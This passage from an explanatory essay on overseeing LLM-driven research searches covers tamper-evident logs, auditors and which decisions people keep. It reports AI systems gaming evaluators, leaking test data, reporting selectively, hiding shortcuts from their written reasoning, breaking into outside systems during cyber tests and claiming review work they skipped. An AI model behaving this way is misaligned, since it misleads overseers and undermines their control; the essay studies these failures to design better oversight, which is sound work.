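Suppose the strategist favours the missed-doses explanation and proposes the query that best separates it from the alternative. The hospital might log this proposal as follows.

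| Field | Entry 37 |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Readmission rate among patients who live with others and take ten or more medicines |
| Hypothesis at the time | Patients who live alone miss doses |
| Prediction | 14% if the hypothesis is right, 30% if only the medicines matter |
| Stated reason | The two explanations differ most for this group |
| Model and settings | Exact version of the model, temperature (how randomly it picks words), reasoning effort |
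| Full prompt | Complete text, including an analyst's note about living alone |
| Data version | Extract of 2 November 2026, 10,000 rows, with a fingerprint of the file |
| Results visible | Entries 1 to 36 |
| Time of proposal | 10:42:07 |
| Decision | Accepted without changes by the analyst on duty, 10:51:30 |
| Time of execution | 10:53:12 |
| Outcome | 348 of 1,200 patients came back (29%) |

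A log should record the exact version of the model, because companies update and withdraw their models. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had to replace a model in one of the systems they were testing because its developer had retired it. A hospital that records only "Claude" or "GPT" may be unable to tell later whether a different result came from the data or from a model update.

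A log of the full prompt shows any hints that people gave the model. For example, Ai2 says AutoDiscovery's website lets users paste lessons from earlier runs into a field that steers the next run. A log that listed only the tested hypotheses would leave those lessons out.

The "results visible" field can reveal a problem that the times alone would not. Suppose entry 20 had already reported that 588 of all 2,000 patients on ten or more medicines came back. Subtracting the 240 already known among those who live alone gives 348, so the strategist could have worked out the result of entry 37 before proposing the test. A correct prediction would then not count as evidence, even though the times would be in the right order.

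### Writing first and deleting nothing

The system has to save the proposal, hypothesis and prediction before the engine runs. Otherwise the strategist, or a person, could write a hypothesis to fit the result. The decision and the outcome go into the log as separate records that refer back to entry 37, so nobody has to edit the original entry to add them.

Rejected and failed proposals have to stay in the log too. Suppose a run produces 120 proposals. The analyst rejects 20 of them, 8 programs crash, and 92 return results. The final report describes five findings, each with a p-value of 0.01, while the other 87 p-values are all above 0.10. If a reader assumes that the engine ran only five tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the fifth finding is 0.10 and all five pass. With 92 tests the limit is 5 × 0.10 / 92 = 0.0054, and none of them do. (Even 92 may be too low if the strategist chose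 later tests by looking at earlier results from the same patients.)

A rejected proposal counts as a test if the analyst looked at relevant data before rejecting it. It counts if she saw a chart of the group and found nothing interesting, but not if she turned it down only because it made no medical sense. A crashed program may also count, because it may have printed part of its results before it failed.

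The rejections can also show human bias. If the analyst rejected most of the tests that could have refuted the missed-doses explanation, nobody could tell from the 92 results alone.

### Chained hashes

A log on the hospital's own computer is easy to edit. Chained hashes make later edits visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, which serves as the text's fingerprint. The same text always gives the same string, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string. To form a chain, the system computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

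hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ followed by entry n)

H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash of entry n. If someone later changes the prediction in entry 37 from 14 to 29 percent, the stored h₃₇ no longer matches the entry. If they then recompute h₃₇, h₃₈ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

This isn't enough, because a person who controls the log can recompute the whole chain in seconds. The hospital therefore has to regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the team, such as its ethics committee. The committee learns nothing about the patients or the hypotheses from the hash. If it received the hash of entry 40 on Monday and finds a different hash for that entry in the log on Friday, someone changed one of the first 40 entries in between.

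A chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the team didn't do a second, unlogged run. The engine can help by rejecting any proposal without a log number, much as Sargsyan's system rejects tests that bypass its error allowance. But an analyst with a copy of the table on a laptop could still run anything outside the engine. The hospital can at least keep the only copy of the held-out patients' data where nothing but the logged engine can read it.

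### Questions a log can answer

A short program can compute the answers to most of an outside reviewer's questions from the fields above. For the run of 120 proposals, the answers might look like this.

| Question | Fields to compare | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many tests did the engine complete? | Outcomes | 92 |
| Did each reported hypothesis come before its result? | Times, results visible | Yes for four findings; earlier counts already implied the fifth |
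| How often did the strategist test against its own hypothesis? | Hypothesis, proposal | 18 conflicting and 64 agreeing tests; 10 proposals had no hypothesis |
| Which findings began with the model? | First entry to name the pattern, earlier prompts | Three; the analyst's notes had mentioned the other two |

The third answer gives 0.28 conflicting tests for every agreeing one, towards the low end of the range Jhaveri and colleagues measured on Wason's task. As on that task, a low ratio is a reason to look at the tests themselves, but it doesn't prove bias.

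The fourth answer doesn't measure the model's net contribution, because a log can't show what the loop without the model would have found.

Logs also let researchers see how a search went wrong. Miao and colleagues had their agents' notes and every model the agents had fitted, so they could trace how agents with opposite beliefs diverged.

### Reviewing with and without the log

Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help a reviewer. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that use language models to carry out a research project and write a paper about it. The systems worked on an invented task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data.

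In one experiment, the researchers secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the answers in the test data, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored about 80 or 70 percent. Three of the 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent because, as the code showed, the system had tested its method on part of the data or on new data it had made up. It did the same in two other runs, as did Agent Laboratory in two of its 20. Neither paper from those two Agent Laboratory runs mentioned this, though the logs contained the explanation that a smaller or artificial data set would speed up the work.

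Luo and colleagues also tested for selective reporting. They gave each system five candidate studies and asked which was best. They then reversed the test scores, so that the study with the worst results in training and validation had the best result on the test data. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that study before the change, but chose it 49 percent of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 percent. Readers of the paper see only the chosen study, and its reported score is too high if it was picked by its test score, for the same reason that the luckiest of many patient groups looks impressive.

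The main comparison used an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of four flaws, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It first received only each project's paper, and then the paper with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly chosen test data sets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
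| Test data leaked into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measure of success | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51 percent of the time from the papers alone, which is no better than chance, and 74 percent of the time with the logs and code. The improvement was statistically significant for every flaw and is large enough to support the researchers' proposal that journals require logs and code for work done by AI.

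Even so, 74 percent is far from reliable. Suppose only 10 of every 100 projects had a given flaw. An auditor with the average rates in the table would flag about 8 of those 10, and about 27 of the 90 without the flaw. More than three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong, so a person would have to check each one. A newer model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025.

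The test may also have been easier than real auditing because the auditor knew which flaw to look for. Some flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand and altered the logs to match. The evidence was therefore always present, whereas a real system might do something that never appears in its log. The auditor also received the logs and the code together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the logs alone would help.

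In later work, Bertran and colleagues' auditor, which had full transcripts, also caught many of the runs with biased instructions. Balaji and colleagues found that written reports left out some decisions, which helps explain why Luo and colleagues' auditor did so poorly with the paper alone.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026, a search by language models led to a public argument about who had guided it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system in DNA data, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing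 tool, but the new system's function is still unknown.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives details of the run from Anthropic's preprint. The team wrote one research brief asking for new systems built around this type of enzyme in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. The discovery came from a side path, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye".

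Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this account. He told CNN that Anthropic's result is "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished work. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the rival researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022.

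Mestre at first wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Anthropic denies this, saying that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them, according to an article The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and says he could not demonstrate it. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies.

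Other scientists are divided too. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who thinks such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them. He also pointed out that senior molecular biologists make up four of the paper's six authors. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real change, because an agent was given a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

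A complete suggestion log could settle part of this. It would contain the exact wording of the brief, any earlier briefs for the same search, and every message from a person during the run. If the team wrote a single brief that never mentioned repeats, Anthropic's account would be hard to dispute. If the log showed several earlier searches, with a new brief after each, Mestre's suspicion would look much better founded. The log could also show how people chose among the 19 reports. (Recul puts the number at 20, a small discrepancy that the log would also resolve.)

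But people could read the same log and still disagree about whether to call the search "autonomous". Someone chose this family of enzymes and this database, and that choice may have required years of expertise even if it was written down in one sentence.

The log of the run would also not show whether Claude had already learned of the pattern in training. Checking that would require a record of the training data. The log could not show who found the pattern first either, because that depends on Mestre's drafts. As Recul notes, nobody outside can yet compare the two bodies of evidence. In such cases, it could help if researchers deposited the hash of an unpublished draft with an outside party. They could later reveal the draft and prove that it existed when the hash was deposited.

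### When the stated reason is not the real one

The stated reason deserves the least trust of any field in the log. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates other text, and the explanation may leave out what actually determined the choice.

Luo and colleagues asked Agent Laboratory to pick 4 of 20 data sets and shuffled the list for every run. In 82 percent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, whichever they were. A reviewer with a single log entry could easily have missed the effect of list order, since any four data sets can be justified somehow. The pattern became obvious only over many runs with different orders. This is another reason to store the full prompt, because a summary would probably leave out the order of the options.

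Training can make a model's written reasons less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), from Google, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, which could have looked like an improvement, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

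A hospital that only sends prompts to a finished model isn't training it, so the result doesn't apply directly. The result is still a good reason not to score a strategist on its explanations. If the analyst rejects every proposal whose stated reason is a hunch, and the strategist sees those rejections, it may learn to fill the log with more scientific-sounding reasons for the same proposals.

The hospital can test a stated reason by changing what it refers to. If the strategist's stated reason for choosing a group is the result in entry 20, the hospital can replay the prompt several times with that result removed or altered and see whether the proposal changes. It can also compare stated reasons with actions. If the strategist's stated aim is repeatedly to refute its hypothesis, but it proposes tests that fit the hypothesis, its stated reasons are unreliable.

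### Volume and privacy

Logs are easy to store but may take a long time to read. The agents in the enzyme search used 215.6 million tokens, according to Constantin, which is about 160 million words at three-quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute would need over five years of full-time work to read them all, although much of the text is probably the same material read again by different agents.

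Since people can't read every entry, they should read all those that lead to a reported finding, which will be few, and a random sample of the rest. The sample will probably include some common faults, but it can easily miss rare ones. If 50 of 500 entries are faulty, a sample of 30 has only about a 4 percent chance of missing them all. If 5 are faulty, the chance is about 73 percent. Finding rare faults requires automatic checks on every entry, such as a program that looks for results dated earlier than their proposals.

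A full log of the hospital search would also contain medical information. Prompts may include patients' records, and even a summary can identify someone if the group is small enough. AutoDiscovery's website asks users to confirm that their data are not confidential. According to Ai2, it deletes the data seven days after the analysis but keeps the hypotheses, plans, code and results. Deletion protects the data, but nobody can then rerun the analysis unless the user has kept a copy. A hash of the original file, recorded in the log, would show whether that copy matches.

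Deleting a patient's details from a chained log would normally break the chain. The hospital can avoid this by keeping prompts and detailed results in a separate, restricted store and putting only their hashes in the log. It can then delete a prompt without breaking the chain. Each text needs a long random string added before hashing. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry, such as "diabetes = yes", and confirm the guess by hashing it.

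### Legal duties

The law requires some of these records, depending on what the hospital does with the results. If the results support a new drug, American rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11, in effect since 1997) can apply. These require a computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of who created, changed or deleted a record, and changes must not hide the earlier version. An append-only log fits this well. Since 2005, the HIPAA Security Rule has also required American hospitals to be able to record and examine activity in computer systems that hold patients' health information.

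The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and companies and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Software that helps decide which patients receive follow-up care might fall under this rule as a medical device. A system developed and used only for scientific research is exempt. The requirements were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a hospital would need to check which dates apply to its system.

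European data protection law, which has applied since May 2018, limits how long an organisation may keep personal data, with some exceptions for research. None of these laws specifically requires a hospital to keep the hypotheses it rejected. A team that records only what the law requires could therefore comply and still be unable to say how many tests it ran to reach a finding.

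## Which decisions should people and independent checks keep?

A log can show that the strategist changed the score halfway through a run, but by the time anyone reads it, the search may have used half its budget on the new score. So the hospital has to decide beforehand which steps the strategist may take alone. The best guide is how much harm a wrong decision could do and whether anyone could undo it. A bad proposal wastes one test, but a bad change to the score misdirects every later test, and a bad change to patients' care can injure someone.

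| Decision | Who makes or enforces it | Failure this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a test | Strategist | People spend their time approving thousands of cheap tests |
| Ranking the proposals | Strategist | Weak proposals use up the budget first |
| Access to data | Engine | The strategist reads the held-out patients' records |
| Budget | Engine | The run includes extra tests that nobody counts |
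| Permitted operations | Engine | Generated code alters the records, the log or an outside system |
| Changing the score | Person | The score rises but the findings are no better |
| Unlocking held-out data | Person | The strategist retests until something passes by luck |
| Declaring a finding | Separate check, then a person | The hospital reports a chance pattern or a set-up error as a discovery |
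| Acting on a finding | Person responsible for the patients | Patients receive care that a true pattern doesn't justify |

The engine can enforce limits on data, budget and operations because a program can check them without understanding the hypothesis. No program can determine whether readmission within 30 days is still the right target, or whether a pattern justifies sending nurses to patients' homes.

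Ranking gives the strategist more influence than the table suggests. If the analyst reads only the top 20 of 500 proposals, the strategist has in effect rejected the other 480. Some of the proposals she reads should therefore be chosen at random.

### Why the strategist should not control the score

Suppose the strategist favours a group of 50 patients, 60 percent of whom came back. The hospital's formula gives this group a score of 0.00225, far below the 0.012 for the 800 patients who live alone and take many medicines. The strategist then suggests leaving group size out of the formula, on the grounds that doctors care most about patients at very high risk. The small group would then score 0.45 and the large one 0.15.

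The argument is reasonable, and the hospital might want to accept it. But the favoured group has moved from last to first without any new evidence about patients. A person who doesn't know which groups would benefit should decide whether to change the score, and then apply any new score to every group.

A strategist that never changes the score can still exploit a fault in it. If one proposal in 1,000 does so, a run of 500 proposals has a 39 percent chance of including at least one, and a run of 5,000 has a 99 percent chance. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when a search builds on its best results, a single solution with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the whole population. In the paper's system, a separate agent inspects every program that passes the evaluator, and programs suspected of cheating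 cannot become parents.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that shrink a language model's cache, the working memory it builds up while reading a long text. The evaluator measured how well the model answered questions afterwards. The winning programs from two runs each scored 95.6, almost exactly the score with no shrinking, because they kept the entire cache. After the researchers repaired the programs and made them discard 88 percent of the cache, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

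In a later run, a legitimate program reached 90.7, close to the researchers' best result of 91.2. About 190 rounds later, another program that kept everything scored 95.6 and replaced it as the best. Poudel and colleagues now have the evaluator reject such output as invalid instead of scoring it.

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI claimed that its system had made programs for graphics chips many times faster, but outside analysts could not verify the speed-ups. The company then acknowledged that the system had found a fault in the evaluation code and had sometimes avoided the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

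Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve have had the same problem. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a number that falls as a step-by-step procedure simplifies a geometric shape. Early candidates relied on data that revealed how many steps had already happened, much as the second admission file reveals a readmission. Refining the score and the rest of the set-up took more time than tuning the model. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They also saw it exploit gaps in the programs that checked its answers, and call the choice of checker critical.

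NIST, the US government's standards institute, argues that a measurement fails whenever a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model meant to cheat. A team therefore doesn't need to establish the model's intent. NIST also cites an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more often on tasks that no model could solve honestly, so a team that adopts a more capable model to direct its search may also need a better evaluator.

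In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and argue that the same optimisation produces both the discoveries and the exploits. A separate check can remove the exploits afterwards and leave the discoveries, which makes it a better remedy than making the strategist less inventive.

### Limits that exist only in words

In the run where a cheat displaced the honest program, it did so by rewriting code that was supposed to be off-limits. Comments in the program marked the protected code, but the search software applied the edit anyway. Poudel and colleagues estimate that about ten lines of code would make the software refuse such edits.

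Instructions in a prompt are no more dependable. Sargsyan's generated programs read the validation file whenever the prompt rewarded accuracy alone, and stopped only when the operating system removed the file. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no access, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

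The hospital should therefore run the strategist's code under an account that can't open the held-out records, on a machine with no outside connection. The program that counts tests should run under a different account, so that generated code can't reset the count.

### Separate roles in a study of 324 papers

A recent finance study shows how such a division works in practice. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents re-examine 324 papers, up from ten in their earlier work. The papers were on 13 natural experiments, which are events, such as a new state law, that affect some firms but not others.

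For most papers, an agent first rebuilds the data from the original sources. It is not allowed to test whether the event affected any outcome, so it can't adjust the sample to make the result look right. Another agent then estimates the paper's main result. If the estimate differs from the published figure by more than 10 percent (with an allowance for rounding), an auditor looks for errors in the data and code. The auditor is not allowed to search for an analysis that comes closer to the published number.

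The rest of the process resembles their earlier system. One agent lists the choices that could affect the result, typically 26, and a second, the choice auditor, rates the options. The auditor combines the acceptable options for the most important choices into a grid, typically of 192 analyses, and selects the significance test. Another agent estimates the alternatives only after the auditor has finished. A different agent reviews the output of each step, and a script must approve the files before the next step begins.

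Having separate agents audit the work greatly reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. In the first round, the agents that checked the estimation code found 67 critical errors and 371 serious ones. Forty-nine papers, or 15 percent, had at least one critical error. By the end, the agents had resolved all the critical errors, but 108 serious ones remained open in 69 papers.

On average, 25 percent of a paper's analyses supported its claim, meaning that the effect had the published direction and a p-value below 0.10. The choice auditor could have lowered this figure by rating a paper's own method invalid, so Gao and Xiao had another agent put the papers' own options back into the grids. Among the papers this affected, average support rose only from 23 to 26 percent, so the auditor's exclusions explain little of the low figure.

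Every agent ran on one of two Claude models, so an auditor may miss the same errors as the agent it checks. In Gao and Xiao's earlier study, another company's model gave a different verdict on four of the ten papers.

### From a surprising result to a finding

AutoDiscovery's breast cancer project shows that turning highly ranked hypotheses into findings can take a lot of work. After the first run produced nothing clinically useful, an oncologist spent about four hours commenting on 26 of its hypotheses, in notes of 1 to 47 words. Majumder and colleagues gave these notes to the system, which then generated another 500 hypotheses. Of these, 108 gained support, and the researchers focused on the 13 with the largest rises in belief.

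They judged that the top two hypotheses had no immediate use and pursued the third. It concerned invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that doctors had thought provoked little immune response. The hypothesis was that two genes that help restrain immune cells, PDCD1 and CD274, are more active in lobular tumours than in the more common ductal ones. If so, drugs that release this restraint might help some patients whom several trials had excluded. Choosing this hypothesis required medical judgement, which the ranking could not supply. The idea had some precedent, because earlier studies of the same data had suggested a stronger immune response in lobular tumours.

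The researchers then used a second patient data set to test whether the pattern was peculiar to the first. It included 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours of the most common subtype. Median PDCD1 activity was 5.54 in the lobular tumours and 5.48 in the ductal ones (p = 0.034). For CD274, the medians were 5.51 and 5.45 (p = 0.032). These p-values are stronger evidence than similar ones from the original run would be, because the researchers had already settled on one hypothesis. But the differences are small, and neither result would pass a strict correction for two tests, which requires a p-value below 0.025. The activity of the two genes may well be correlated, too.

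Measurements of gene activity don't show which cells are responsible, so the researchers stained tissue from 12 lobular tumours and counted immune cells. They found more T cells carrying PD-1, the protein that PDCD1 encodes, than in healthy breast tissue. This was direct evidence that the immune cells were present, but the comparison included no ductal tumours, so it couldn't show whether lobular tumours contain more of these cells than ductal ones.

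Ai2 (2026) told its newsletter readers that the follow-up had confirmed the signal. That is fair for the second data set but too strong for the tissue samples. The researchers were more careful about treatment, cautioning that the results don't prove immunotherapy would work, according to the technology news site GeekWire. They recommend testing it in these patients, which is reasonable. A doctor could accept the finding and still have no grounds to change a patient's treatment before such a trial.

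### Using scarce review time

The oncologist spent ten minutes on each hypothesis, so reviewing all 500 would have taken 83 hours. Generating and testing them cost about $100. Expert attention is by far the scarcer resource, so a team has to choose what to review.

Suppose the hospital's strategist makes 5,000 proposals a month, and its reviewers have 40 hours, enough to review 240 of them. They could divide their time as follows.

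| Proposals to review | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Those behind a reported finding or a request to change the score or unlock data | 40 | Stop the costliest errors |
| Random draw from the rest | 120 | Estimate how common faults are |
| Those that automatic checks flag, for example after a sudden jump in score | 80 | Catch rare faults |

If the random draw contains no faulty proposals, the true fault rate is probably below 3/120 = 2.5 percent (with 95 percent confidence). Up to about 125 proposals a month could still be faulty, though most of those would only waste a test. The flagged proposals can't be part of this estimate, because the checks picked them for looking suspicious.

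Reviewers also miss errors, particularly when they trust the system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from about 82 percent to 45 percent.

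The hospital could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the strategist's. It could also estimate how many faults they miss by adding 20 proposals with known faults to the queue. If they catch 12 of these, they probably miss about 40 percent of the real faults too. Finding three faults in the random draw would then suggest that it contains about five.

Handing the first reading to another model saves time but creates a similar problem. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading agents on reviewing collections of files. In two-thirds of runs, the agent didn't open every file, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user. Runs with such misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered everything. A simple program can catch skipped files by comparing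 the files the agent opened with those it was supposed to read.

Deciding which results matter is harder to delegate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. A strategist that judged its own results could therefore overlook the important ones and overrate the others.

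In an earlier round of the same project, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who knew the set-up would probably have recognised the mistake quickly, but someone who read only the conclusions might not have.

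### The case against approving every step

Requiring a person to approve each proposal can remove the benefit of automation. In the second breast cancer run, 500 approvals at ten minutes each would have added about ten working days. A reviewer who has accepted hundreds of routine requests may also stop reading them, in which case the approvals would offer little protection. An analyst with a favourite explanation may reject the tests most likely to refute it.

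Human guidance doesn't always improve the search. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. Comparing only the agents' best methods somewhat overstates their performance, but the methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for.

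In that experiment, people still chose the benchmarks used to judge what worked. This arrangement suits fields with a reliable automatic evaluator. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that acceptance by such an evaluator is strong grounds for belief, but that many scientific questions lack one. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second AI system proved that it worked, and a third turned the proof into a form that Lean could check. Nobody needed to approve the thousands of attempts along the way, but someone had to check that the formal statement matched the intended problem.

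Even in mathematics, the score may cover only part of the question. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to propose constructions that a program could check in a limited set of cases. The mathematicians designed the score, interpreted the results and supplied the arguments for the general theorems.

Light oversight is also enough when a person can judge the output at a glance and its effects can be undone. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

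The hospital has no evaluator as strict as Lean, but it can still let the strategist explore without approvals, using data from the 6,000 patients set aside for the search. A bad proposal wastes only a few seconds of computing, and the hospital can test anything promising separately on the other 4,000 patients. But if the strategist's results went straight into discharge plans, someone would need to approve each proposal, because a patient could be harmed before anyone had tested the pattern.
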